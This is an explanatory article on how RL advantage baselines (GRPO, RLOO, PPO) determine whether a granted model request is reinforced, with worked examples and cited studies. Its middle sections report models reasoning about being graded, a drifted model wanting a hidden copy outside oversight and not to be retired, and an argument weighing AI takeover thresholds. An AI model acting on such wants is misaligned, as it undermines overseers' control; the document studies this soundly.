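# Advantage baselines and whether a granted model request is reinforced

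## What it means for a granted request to be reinforced

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language model training in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring process gives each attempt a number, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make the better-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Models often go through this stage while working as agents with tools and time limits, and they may make requests, such as for another tool, a longer deadline, permission to stop, or a message to be passed on to somebody. A developer who always grants these requests may wonder whether doing so teaches the model to ask more. That depends on the training rule. Most current methods compare each attempt's score with a reference value, the baseline, and reinforce only the difference, called the advantage.

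Suppose a coding model has thirty minutes to repair a date-handling library. After twenty-five minutes, it calls a tool for requesting more time and writes that it needs another fifteen minutes. The environment grants the request. The model stops at minute thirty-eight, and a hidden test suite runs against its code. Twelve of the twenty tests pass, so the training process records a score of 0.6.

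Getting an extension, receiving a reward, and becoming more likely to ask again are separate events, although in ordinary speech we would say that a model that asked for time and got it was rewarded for asking. The extension happens inside the episode, and the model can read about it in its own transcript. The reward is the 0.6 that the training process assigns at the end, regardless of whether the events of the episode matched the model's preferences. Becoming more likely to ask again is a change in the weights, and it shows only in later episodes. A model can therefore get its extension, earn a positive score, and still be less likely to ask after the update.

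### From a score to a change in behaviour

A language model reads and writes word fragments called tokens. A rollout, or episode, is one attempt, from the first token the model writes to the final score. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and samples one. Multiplying the probabilities of the sampled tokens gives the probability of the whole output. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, which is easier to handle, so the formulas use log-probabilities. A token with probability 0.2 has a log-probability of about −1.6, and raising that number towards zero makes the token more likely.

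A policy-gradient method changes the log-probabilities of sampled tokens in proportion to how well the episode went. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model as a rule for choosing actions.) Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the basic algorithm, REINFORCE. For a single sampled action the update is:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

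Here θ stands for the weights, α for the step size, r for the reward and b for the baseline. The last factor is the direction in weight space that increases the probability of action a after the text s. The bracketed term is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the model more likely to repeat the action, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero leaves the weights unchanged.

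The environment's reply, "extension granted", is also part of the episode. In Lambert's derivation of the update, the probability of the full episode includes terms for how the environment responds, but those terms do not depend on the model's weights, so they drop out of the gradient. The update can therefore reinforce the request but not the environment's decision to grant it. That decision affects the update only through its effect on the rest of the episode and on r.

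Current methods differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a critic, a second learned model that predicts the reward from each point inside the episode. The cheaper approach is to sample several rollouts of the same prompt, called a group, and compare them with one another. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced, subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

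$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each rollout with the average of the others and skips the division:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

Many recipes add a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards an earlier reference model, though Lambert notes that training for reasoning often omits it.

Suppose the training process samples the library repair four times, and only the third rollout asks for more time.

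| Rollout | Request | Reward | Reward minus mean | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.0 | +0.2 | +1.41 | +0.27 |
| 2 | none | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | asked, granted | 0.6 | −0.2 | −1.41 | −0.27 |
| 4 | none | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. Rollout 3 got its extension and a positive reward, but both methods still make its tokens less likely because the other three rollouts averaged 0.87. Rollouts 2 and 4 scored well, but their rewards equal the mean, so their tokens aren't pushed in either direction. If rollouts 1 and 3 swapped scores, the signs of their advantages would also swap, even though the grant would be unchanged. The scores are invented and the results follow from the published formulas, so no experiment was run or needed.

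Methods without a critic give every token in a rollout the same advantage, so rollout 3's advantage applies to the request as well as to the import statements, even though the request may have had nothing to do with the low score. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which hides how much the rewards differ. Rewards of 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.50 would produce the same GRPO column in the table, with its values of ±1.41. Lambert describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that removes this division, and shows that its advantage equals RLOO's multiplied by a constant, which is three quarters for a group of four.

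The baseline flipped the sign of the update for rollout 3, whose tokens would have been pushed up by a factor of 0.6 with b set to zero. But subtracting a baseline makes no difference to the update averaged over all the samples the model might have produced. Much of the argument about granted requests depends on why this is true.

We can treat the model's decision at minute twenty-five as a single choice between asking, with probability 0.2, and carrying on, with probability 0.8. One adjustable number, a logit, controls the odds. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logit is 0.8 when the model asks and −0.2 when it carries on. If every episode scores 0.6 either way and there is no baseline, each sampled request pushes the logit up by 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and each sampled decision to carry on pushes it down by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Weighted by how often each happens, the average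 push is 0.2 × 0.48 − 0.8 × 0.12 = 0. With a baseline of 0.6, every push is zero, so the baseline removes the noise without changing the average.

The general version takes one line. Since a probability times the gradient of its logarithm is just the gradient of the probability, any baseline b(s) that ignores which action the model sampled contributes

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

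Because probabilities sum to one, subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the rollout being scored leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. RLOO meets this condition exactly, because it computes each rollout's baseline only from the other rollouts. GRPO also divides by a standard deviation that includes the rollout's own reward, so this proof does not cover that division.

If a model's requests are always granted and its episodes score the same whether or not it asks, the reward does not, in expectation, push the model to ask more often, with or without a baseline. This expectation is taken over everything the model might have sampled. A real training run uses only a few sampled rollouts, so its updates can still push the model toward asking more or less often.

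### Reward changes the model and never reaches it

In the usual policy-gradient set-up, the model does not receive the reward. During the episode it reads the prompt, its own earlier tokens and whatever the tools return. The test suite runs after the model has finished, and the reward of 0.6 goes to the optimiser. The next episode begins with slightly different weights and, unless somebody has built a memory, no record of the last one. If anything, the extension is closer to a reward in the everyday sense, such as wages, because the model reads that it has fifteen more minutes and can use them.

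A positive advantage strengthens whatever produced the sampled tokens, including parts that didn't help. Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent kept running right, because running right had accompanied success in every training episode. A request can spread the same way. If the episodes in which the model asks for more time happen to score higher than the others, asking becomes more common, even if the model finished early and never used the extension.

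The main reply to this picture is that language models are trained on a great deal of text about reinforcement learning before their first reinforcement learning update, so a model may already reason about how somebody will score its work. When that reasoning leads to better scores, training strengthens it. A model could then come to aim at the score, or at something that closely tracks it, without ever seeing it.

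There is evidence that models think about how they are scored. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the technical report published alongside the models, describes a search for this kind of thinking. The search found significant rates of reasoning about being graded, some of it absent from the model's written reasoning. Awareness of the grader increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. These findings fall well short of showing that the model wants a high score above other things.

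Even if the reply is entirely right, the update rule stays the same. A score-seeking model would make the requests it expected to raise its score, and the size of the update would still be determined by reward minus baseline. The difference is that a developer could also offer such a model a higher score, which it might accept.

### What models have asked for

This question matters because models do make requests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) gives the clearest example. In an independent welfare assessment, Eleos AI Research found that the model consistently asked for persistent memory, more self-knowledge and a reduced tendency to hedge.

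Anthropic also had another of its models, Claude Opus 4.6, interview Mythos Preview about 17 aspects of its situation, roughly 50 times for each. Mythos Preview reported consistently negative feelings about abusive users and about its lack of input into its own training and deployment. Strictly, these are complaints rather than requests. The interviewer then asked for a change that might improve matters, so any suggestions that followed were prompted. Only 2.1% of the model's ratings of its own sentiment were stronger than mildly negative or mildly positive.

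By June the answers had become more specific. Anthropic ran around 40 interviews with Mythos 5 on each of 41 opening questions. On training and deployment, the model asked for "consultation-only input", which is much less than a veto. It said it wanted to be able to end interactions with abusive users, which it described as a minimal form of control rather than relief from distress. It said it would prefer some kind of memory, and feedback on how its actions affect users, so it could learn from its mistakes. It did not ask for rights, power or persistence, and it turned down a hypothetical offer of full control over its deployment.

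The model's requests are different when a long conversation has drawn it out of its usual assistant character. Anthropic illustrated this with three transcripts of simulated therapy sessions. In one, the model asked to be thanked by name. In another, it expressed a desire for a hidden copy of itself running outside Anthropic's oversight, and in the third, a desire not to be retired. Thanking the model is easy, but no sensible developer would grant it a hidden copy, so a policy of granting requests has to specify which ones. Anthropic measured a low rate of such drift overall.

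Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1, when offered various changes to its circumstances, most often prioritised hearing about its harmful mistakes and being consulted about variants of itself without safeguards. In a similar exercise in June, Anthropic made Mythos 5 choose between changes to its own situation and gains in helpfulness, and persistent memory was among the changes it preferred least. This result is one reason to be careful about inferring a preference from a request.

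Unlike the coding model's request, these are answers from interviews that Anthropic ran as evaluations. The interviews had no test suite and no group of rollouts to compare, so there was no advantage. If Anthropic built a memory system because Mythos 5 had said it would like one, no update would reinforce that answer.

One episode in the June card could easily mislead on this point. Recent Claude models had expressed a desire for more consultation, so Anthropic consulted the base model of Mythos 5 and three snapshots from later in training. It interviewed each of the four ten times, using 35 fixed questions. In all 30 interviews with the later snapshots, the model asked for the consultation to become a standing institution. The request also grew from snapshot to snapshot. The earliest of the three asked Anthropic to preserve the process, the next asked for it to be repeated wherever training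 changed notably, and the last warned that "pilots die quietly" and asked for owners and procedures.

Granting this request can't have reinforced it, even though the later snapshots' firmer requests look like a response to the concession. Anthropic ran every one of these interviews after training had finished, so being consulted couldn't have changed any snapshot's weights. Half of the interviews included a summary written by the previous snapshot, but the request also appeared in the other half. Something else in training made the later snapshots firmer about it.

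Later models can also learn a way of asking more slowly and without any reward, because accounts of what earlier models asked for and got can end up in their training text. A similar effect may explain why the worry that training has shaped a model's self-reports appeared in about 20% of summarised opinions from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but in about 80% of those from Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic saw no change in its training that would justify the rise, and thought that more discussion of the problem in the training data might explain it.

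### The case for granting cheap requests, and the worry about it

Alex Mallen argues for granting models' requests in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The argument is mainly about safety, with the model's own interests as one consideration among several. Training may well leave models with preferences that nobody intended. Some of these will be easy to satisfy, and refusing them for no good reason turns a cooperative situation into an adversarial one. Mallen would therefore have developers grant nearly everything a model wants that is easy to provide, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. Granting these requests must also not make the model's misaligned aims more ambitious or significantly reduce the model's usefulness.

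Mallen's main comparison is to hunger. A decent person can want food, but almost anyone who had to lie or steal to eat probably would. If developers meet a model's easily satisfied wants, it has less to gain from taking control or helping someone else take it, and it has something to lose if they catch it misbehaving. It also has a reason to be open about what it wants. If it is otherwise inclined to help, it can concentrate on its task, which matters most for work that developers cannot easily check, such as alignment research. Mallen adds that keeping such bargains builds trust for later ones, and that developers might owe the model something anyway.

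Redwood Research quantifies the argument with a scheme in which developers use real choices to find a payment that the model values about as highly as a 99% chance of the best cheap outcome available. If all of the model's unintended wants are cheap to satisfy, it should then attempt a takeover only when its estimated chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep paying. At 90% confidence, the threshold is about 0.89. That threshold is hard to reach for a model that cannot yet overpower anybody but much easier for a vastly superhuman system, so Mallen does not offer the scheme as a lasting solution.

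The scheme also depends on finding out what the model wants. Mallen tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, which generally denied having preferences. In one of two samples it reluctantly picked a charity donation, and in the other it refused to choose. Some wants are also harder to satisfy than they sound. A high score is easy to grant, unless the model wants the kind of score that brings long-term power.

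One drawback Redwood Research concedes is that a satisfied model may try less hard, though Mallen thinks developers can test for this and perhaps fix it with a little extra training. The more serious drawback is that satisfying a model's other wants could leave a dangerous ambition as its main remaining motive. This could happen if, for example, nine tenths of its motivation is easy to satisfy and one tenth is the ambition. Mallen answers that the model would still care about keeping its payments, and so about not getting caught, which makes it more cautious than a purely ambitious one. That helps, but developers would need to know roughly what share of the model's motives is dangerous, and Mallen accepts that this is harder to establish than a list of its easily satisfied wants.

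Another worry about accommodation is that granting a model's requests during training will teach it to want and demand more, much as giving a child sweets for whining leads to more whining. Mallen concedes a different danger, in which ambitions the model already has become more prominent as its other wants subside. That could happen without any change to the model's weights, whereas the first worry depends on the model learning something.

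Some of that learning can happen within a single episode. A model that reads "extension granted" in its transcript has evidence that asking works, and may ask again later in the episode. This learning needs no weight update, and it disappears with the transcript unless the model has a memory that carries it over.

Sweets directly reinforce a child's habit of asking for them, but in the coding episode the optimiser updates the weights using the test score. Granting an extension therefore reinforces the request only if it leads to a score above the baseline. It often will, because fifteen extra minutes are useful for passing tests. If the extra time turns failures into passes, training will make the request more common, as it would any other useful habit, and the developer may be quite happy with that. If the extra time makes no difference to the score, granting the request won't reinforce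 it through the reward, however often the developer does so.

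## Calculating the push on a request from one group of rollouts

How hard a group of rollouts pushes on a request depends on the share of rollouts that contain the request and how much better or worse those rollouts score than the rest. A developer can read both from the training logs.

The sum is easiest when the model decides whether to ask before it does anything else. Suppose the coding model reads its task and then either asks for an hour instead of thirty minutes or gets straight to work. Every rollout in the group reaches this decision after exactly the same text, so a single probability p of asking covers all of them, and a single logit controls it. (A request midway through an episode is messier, since by then the rollouts have gone their separate ways.)

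### The formula

Let $a_i$ be 1 if rollout i asks and 0 if it doesn't. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logit, which was 0.8 or −0.2 in the earlier example, is then $a_i - p$. The group's push on the logit is the average of these gradients, each multiplied by the rollout's advantage:

$$\text{push}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,(a_i-p)$$

For now the advantage is reward minus the group's mean, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Advantages of this kind always add up to zero, because deviations from an average cancel. The term with p therefore drops out:

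$$\text{push}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i\,\text{asks}}A_i$$

The push on a request is the sum of the advantages of the rollouts that asked, divided by the number of rollouts in the group. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) uses the same step to calculate how a group changes the probability of one answer among several.

Now let q be the share of the group that asks. The group's mean reward is q times the askers' mean plus (1 − q) times the mean of the others, so the average asker sits above the group's mean by (1 − q) times the difference between the two. Askers make up a share q of the group, which gives the central result:

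$$\text{push}=q(1-q)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{ask}}-\bar r_{\text{not}}\big)$$

This is the covariance between reward and asking within the group. The bracket is the reward gap observed in this group. The request becomes more likely if the rollouts that asked scored higher on average than those that didn't, and less likely if they scored lower.

The probability p affects how many rollouts are likely to ask, but once the group exists, the push depends on q and not on p. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the push either. If a grader gives every episode an extra 0.2 for politeness, the mean also rises by 0.2. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) note in *ExTra* that subtracting the mean likewise removes the part of a novel-answer bonus that all the rollouts share. An extra 0.2 only for episodes that contain a request would change the push, because it would widen the reward gap by 0.2.

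GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of the push in a given group but can't change its sign. For rewards of 0 or 1, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove an identity that gives the same result as the covariance formula. Under this identity, the push on a request is the variance of the rewards multiplied by the share of successful rollouts that asked minus the share of failed rollouts that asked. With GRPO's division, the standard deviation replaces the variance.

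### The average over many groups

A single group is one draw. Averaged over all the groups the model might produce, the push becomes

$$\text{expected push}=p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the true reward gap, the difference in expected reward between asking and not asking. This is a special case of a general fact. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that the policy gradient for a prompt is the covariance between the reward and the gradient of the log-probability.

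RLOO has exactly this average. Subtracting the plain group mean, as Dr. GRPO does, multiplies the average by (G − 1)/G, or 7/8 for a group of eight. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) attributes this shrinkage to including each rollout's own reward in the mean. The shrinkage never turns an upward push into a downward one, and a slightly larger learning rate makes up for it.

The factor p(1 − p) matters more. It is largest when the model asks half the time and shrinks towards zero as the model comes closer to never asking or always asking. The table is for a request that raises the average reward by 0.5, with groups of eight and the group-mean baseline.

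| Probability of asking | Chance that a group has both kinds of rollout | Expected push |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | +0.009 |
| 50% | 99% | +0.109 |
| 90% | 57% | +0.039 |
| 99% | 8% | +0.004 |

A very useful request therefore spreads slowly while it is rare, because most groups contain no rollouts that make it. If the model makes a harmful request 99% of the time, most groups contain no rollouts without it, so it fades just as slowly.

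The gap compares rollouts of the same prompt, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't skew it. A model will probably request extra time more often on hard tasks, where it also fails more. Suppose it asks 10% of the time on an easy task that it solves 90% of the time, and 80% of the time on a hard task that it solves 20% of the time, and that asking doesn't affect its success on either. When the two tasks are pooled, rollouts with a request succeed 28% of the time and the others 77%, so asking appears to hurt. Within each group, though, the expected gap is zero, and so is the expected push. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, makes the general point that comparing attempts at the same question cancels out the question's difficulty.

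The gap covers everything that follows from asking, including any planning that composing the request prompts, and the grant is only part of that.

### "Always granted" is different from "always asked for"

A developer who grants every request can still reinforce asking, because the baseline cancels only what happens in every rollout, and a grant happens only where the model asks. If the model asks in half of its rollouts, the baseline is the mean reward across the half with a grant and the half without. Subtracting that mean from every rollout leaves any difference in reward between the two halves unchanged.

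In an example group of eight rollouts, four make a request and the developer grants all four. Each rollout scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Four of the eight pass in each of these cases, so the group's mean score is 0.5.

| Passes among the four that asked | Passes among the four that didn't | Reward gap | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.125 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.125 |

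In the second row, three askers have an advantage of +0.5 and the fourth has −0.5. These add up to 1, and dividing by eight gives a push of 0.125. GRPO would also divide by the standard deviation of 0.5, which doubles the pushes to ±0.25. If the learning rate on this one logit were 1, a push of 0.125 would raise the probability of asking from 50% to about 53%. Real steps are usually much smaller, but they add up for as long as the gap lasts.

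The developer granted every request in all three rows, but the request was reinforced only in the row where the rollouts that made it earned higher rewards. So a request that the model makes half the time and the developer always grants is reinforced if granting it raises the reward. If granting it has no effect on the reward, the average result matches the first row, although chance will often produce one of the other two.

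None of these rows contains a refusal, so the update only compares asking and getting the hour with not asking. It contains no information about how the same request would have scored if the developer had said no.

### When all eight rollouts ask

Now suppose all eight rollouts ask for the hour and get it, and three of them pass. The mean is 0.375. Each of the three successes has an advantage of +0.625 and each of the five failures has −0.375, in line with the general rule that Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give for right-or-wrong rewards. On the decision to ask, which all eight share, the pushes are

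$$3\times 0.625-5\times 0.375=1.875-1.875=0.$$

The three successes push the request up by the same total amount as the five failures push it down, so the net push is zero. The formula also gives zero, since q is 1 and q(1 − q) is zero. The group has no reward gap to measure because none of its rollouts left out the request.

*SALT* (2026) shows this in general. It splits each rollout's gradient into a part shared by all the rollouts and a remainder, and shows that subtracting the group's mean cancels the shared part. The paper addresses wasted computation, since extra rollouts that resemble the existing ones add little to the update. For requests, the result means that a habit the model shows in every rollout is neither reinforced nor discouraged.

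Granting a request that the model always makes doesn't strengthen the request, which is reassuring for a developer worried about spoiling the model. But training doesn't remove the request either, even if it is a bad one. If the hour-long episodes waste compute and pass only three times in eight, when episodes without the request would pass six times in eight, the group contains no evidence of the difference. The request persists until a rollout omits it or something other than this comparison changes it.

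When seven of the eight rollouts ask and the total stays at three passes, the sign of the push depends on whether the eighth rollout passed. If it failed, three of the seven askers passed, so the gap is 3/7 and the push is +0.047. If it passed, only two of the seven askers passed, so the gap is −5/7 and the push is −0.078. A quicker way to calculate the push is to reverse the sign of the eighth rollout's advantage and divide by eight. This works because the eight advantages add up to zero, so the reversed value equals the seven askers' total.

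A single rollout can thus decide whether a nearly universal habit becomes more or less likely, and it may have passed or failed for reasons unrelated to the request. If the request makes no difference, the lone rollout has a three in eight chance of being one of the three successes. The larger downward pushes then balance the more frequent upward ones on average, but any one update can still go the wrong way.

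*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) writes the group's update as an average over pairs of rollouts, with each pair contributing according to its difference in reward. For the decision to ask, a pair counts only if one rollout asked and the other didn't. A group of eight contains 28 pairs, and 16 of them count if four rollouts asked. If seven asked, seven pairs count, and all of them include the one rollout that didn't ask, which helps explain why it has so much influence. If all eight asked, no pairs count.

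### How exact the cancellation is

The zero push in the all-asking group applies only to the decision to ask, not to how the request is worded. If the three successful rollouts explained why they needed an hour and the five failures gave no reason, the update makes explanations more likely and bare requests less likely. The update also trains everything the model does after the request is granted. If the successes used the extra time to run their own tests while the failures rewrote code that already worked, the model gets better at using an hour. That could widen the reward gap between asking and not asking in a later group where one rollout doesn't ask.

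The pushes on a shared request cancel exactly only if every rollout also carries equal weight. Some training losses divide each rollout's contribution by its length. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) uses one such loss to train coding models. Suppose the three successes are 1,000 tokens long and the five failures are 2,000. The failures then cancel only half of the successes' upward push, so the request becomes more likely even though all eight rollouts made it. If the failures were shorter than the successes, the request would become less likely. The remaining push is small when p is close to 1, because the gradient for asking is 1 − p, but it isn't zero.

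A real network also uses the same weights for all its tokens, so training the model to run tests after the grant may slightly raise or lower the probability of the request. Some evidence suggests that features common to successes and failures change less. Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, divided the internal channels of language models into two sets. In one set, the activity of correct and incorrect rollouts overlapped almost completely, and in a GRPO run on a small Qwen model those channels changed less, relative to their starting activity, than the others. This is weak support, because those channels still changed and their starting activity was unusually large, which by itself makes a relative change look small.

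A request can also appear in every rollout because the developer's software wrote it. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out that such text, like the environment's replies, does not contribute to the gradient. If a template opens every episode with "I would like an hour for this task", the rewards put no push on that sentence.

### Groups in which every advantage is zero

In the all-asking group with three passes, all eight advantages are nonzero. Their pushes cancel on the one decision the rollouts share, which is to ask, but the rest of the text is trained as usual. In a uniform group, all eight rollouts receive the same reward, so each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The rewards then have no effect on the request, the wording, the code or the tests.

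These are the possible cases for a group of eight with right-or-wrong rewards:

| | Some pass, some fail | All pass or all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Some ask, some don't | push on the request follows the reward gap | no push on any token |
| All ask | pushes on the request cancel, other tokens get trained | no push on any token |

An advantage belongs to a rollout, and it is zero when that rollout's reward equals the baseline. All the advantages in a group are zero only when all the rewards are the same. The advantages can therefore be nonzero even if the model always makes the request or the developer always grants it.

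Safety training provides an example of a group that is uniform in both behavior and reward. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a harmful prompt to which the model responds with eight clean refusals, each scoring 1. The update doesn't reinforce refusing, even though that is what the developers want. The model learned nothing when the researchers ran GRPO on 30 prompts, but it did learn when they used 1,000. They suspect uniform groups were the reason, but they didn't report how many there were, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. A request that was granted in each of eight successful episodes would likewise not be reinforced.

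The weights can still change on a uniform group. A KL penalty, if the recipe includes one, will slowly make the request less frequent when the reference model makes it less often. Aphale and Liu also mention weight decay and leftover optimiser momentum, which can change the weights on steps where the rewards contribute nothing.

### How common uniform groups are

If each rollout passes independently with probability s, the chance that a group of eight is uniform is

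$$s^8+(1-s)^8.$$

The chance that a group of eight rollouts is uniform, meaning all succeed or all fail, is under 1% at a success rate of 50%, 43% at 90%, and 85% at 2%. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at least 83.2% of groups should be mixed when the success rate is between 20% and 80%. Aphale and Liu calculate that most groups of eight are uniform when the success rate is below about 8.3%.

Groups at those extremes are common in training. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports logs from a standard GRPO run on MATH, a set of competition problems, with groups of eight. Zero-variance groups appeared in 58.77% of training steps, or 9,922 out of 16,882. The paper describes those steps as guided only by the KL penalty, which implies one group per step, so the figure can be read as a share of groups. It rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in the run.

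Bay and Yearick got a somewhat lower figure from a different set of problems. They used 215,608 mathematics problems from the Big-Math collection, which already had records of how often Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 64 attempts at each problem. The formula predicts that 44% of groups of eight would be uniform, and drawing groups of eight from the recorded attempts gave 43%. The predicted share falls to 32% for groups of sixteen and 17% for groups of 64. For 11.2% of the problems, the model had either always failed or always succeeded, so no group size would produce a mixed group from that record. These figures are for a fixed model. In a simulated training run with 6,000 one-parameter models, the uniform share rose towards 100% as the models mastered their problems.

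Groups with uniform rewards seem more common in tool use than in mathematics, and tool use is the closer match to model requests, since many requests are tool calls. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, trained two small Qwen models to call tools, one on single-turn tasks and one on longer conversations. In both runs, rewards varied between rollouts for only about 20% of prompts, even though the researchers had already removed single-turn tasks that were too easy or too hard. Once the model had solved a prompt in all its rollouts, it usually did so again in the next pass through the data. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports that uniform groups persisted, and tended to become more common, when training agents to operate a phone's screen.

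The estimated share of uniform groups can also be very low. Aphale and Liu estimate it at between 1.5% and 3.2% for a DeepSeek coding model that solved 35% to 41% of its attempts, and at 85% for an overtrained Qwen model whose success rate had fallen to 2%. They calculated both estimates from an average success rate, which understates the share whenever some problems are harder than others. If a model solves half of its problems 80% of the time and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 40%. The formula then gives a share under 2%, but the true share is 58%.

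Some recipes throw out uniform groups and sample replacements. Hu and colleagues ran one of these with groups of six, and it needed an average of 3.05 batches of prompts to fill each training step. This suggests that between a half and two thirds of the groups were uniform, in line with the measurements on MATH.

A large part of training may therefore pass without the rewards pushing on a request at all. The expected push of p(1 − p)Δ needs no further discount for this, because it averages over every group the model might produce, including the uniform ones. Nearly all of these figures come from tasks that score each attempt as right or wrong, whereas the coding model from the library repair is scored on the fraction of tests it passes, and eight rollouts are less likely to tie exactly at 0.6 than at 1.

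## When a low-reward episode pushes against the request it contains

Failed episodes usually have negative advantages, and a negative advantage lowers the probability of the tokens the model sampled. If an episode with a negative advantage contains a request, its update makes the model less likely to ask, provided the decision to ask has a logit of its own. Training as a whole may not have that effect, because sometimes the model reaches the same point and doesn't ask. Those episodes may fail too, and their negative advantages make asking more likely.

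When every rollout faces the choice at the start, the inference does hold on average. The baseline is then the average score of all the rollouts that faced the choice, so if those that asked average below it, those that didn't must average above it. This isn't guaranteed for a request made midway, because much of the group may never reach the point where the model would ask.

### Asking for a hint when stuck

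Suppose the coding model is repairing its library again, and each rollout scores 1 if the repair passes and 0 if it fails. In two thirds of rollouts the work goes smoothly, and 80% of those pass. In the other third, the model introduces a bug it can't find and is stuck by minute twenty-five. 20% of the stuck rollouts pass, so the average reward for the prompt is 0.6. A stuck model asks for a hint with probability 0.7, and the developer always gives one. The hints are useless, so a stuck rollout has the same 20% chance of passing whether or not the model asks.

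With 0.6 as the baseline, the episodes that contain a request have an average advantage of −0.4. But so do the episodes in which the stuck model carries on without asking. The gradient with respect to the logit is 0.3 when the model asks and −0.7 when it doesn't, so the expected push is

$$0.7\times(-0.4)\times 0.3+0.3\times(-0.4)\times(-0.7)=-0.084+0.084=0.$$

Now let the hints be good enough to raise the success rate after asking to 0.5. Episodes with a request still score below the baseline, with an average advantage of −0.1, but the expected push is positive:

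$$0.7\times(-0.1)\times 0.3+0.3\times(-0.4)\times(-0.7)=-0.021+0.084=+0.063.$$

Training makes the request more common even though the average episode containing it has a negative advantage. The push depends on how asking compares with not asking at the same point, and asking is ahead by 0.3. Useful hints would also lift the prompt's average from 0.6 to about 0.67, but both advantages would then fall by the same 0.07, so the push would stay at 0.063. If the hints were distracting and cut the success rate after asking to 0.1, the push would be −0.021. Inferring from the negative advantage that training discourages the request would then give the right answer, but only because asking was worse than carrying on.

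A developer who compares rollouts that contain a request with those that don't will misjudge whether training reinforces asking. With useless hints, 20% of the rollouts with a request pass, against 72% of those without one, because in most of the rollouts without a request the model never got stuck. Even with good hints, the figures are 50% and 72%. Given either gap, the covariance formula would predict a strong push against asking. The formula works here only if the developer leaves out the rollouts where the model never got stuck, since those involve no decision about whether to ask for a hint.

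Requests may also become rarer because the model gets stuck less often. Stuck rollouts score much worse than the others, so training discourages whatever led the model into the bug. If a stuck model still asks 70% of the time, but the share of rollouts that get stuck falls from a third to a tenth, the share containing a request falls from 23% to 7%.

### The push from the episodes actually drawn

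Even when the expected push is zero, individual updates can be quite different. Suppose the stuck model asks for a hint with probability 0.9, the hints are useless, and the baseline exceeds the average reward by 0.4 whether or not the model asks. For simplicity, assume every stuck episode has the average advantage of −0.4.

| What the stuck model does | How often | Push on asking | Probability of asking afterwards |
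|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | 90% | −0.04 | 89.6% |
| Carries on | 10% | +0.36 | 92.8% |

The last column assumes a learning rate of 1 on this logit. The usual sample, in which the model asks, pushes the probability of asking down slightly. The rare sample, in which it doesn't ask, pushes that probability up nine times as hard, so the two balance on average. In a batch of ten stuck episodes, there is a 35% chance that the model asks in all ten, and then every episode pushes the probability down. Someone who saw only a few updates would probably see requests becoming less likely, even though the expected push is zero.

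A group baseline gives the request some protection, because a group in which every rollout fails does not push on it. A baseline from outside the group removes that protection. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) compares each outcome with a historical baseline, so failed episodes can carry negative credit even when no rollout of the same prompt did better. It does this to avoid wasting uniform groups, which made up 430 of 902 recorded groups in a mathematics run. With a historical baseline of 0.6, eight failed rollouts that all ask would each have an advantage of −0.6. At p = 0.9, they would push the request down by 0.06.

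*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) samples each prompt only once and subtracts the mean reward of a batch of different prompts. Hard prompts then tend to produce negative advantages whatever the model does, so a request that appears mostly on hard prompts will usually sit in a penalised episode. The expected push on the request still depends only on whether asking helps, because the scores on other prompts don't depend on whether the model asked on this one. The Nvidia team's controlled comparison is consistent with this, since two runs that differed only in how they allocated rollouts and which mean they subtracted stayed within half a point of each other in average accuracy on competition mathematics. However, the experiment measured accuracy and did not track how often any particular habit occurred as training went on.

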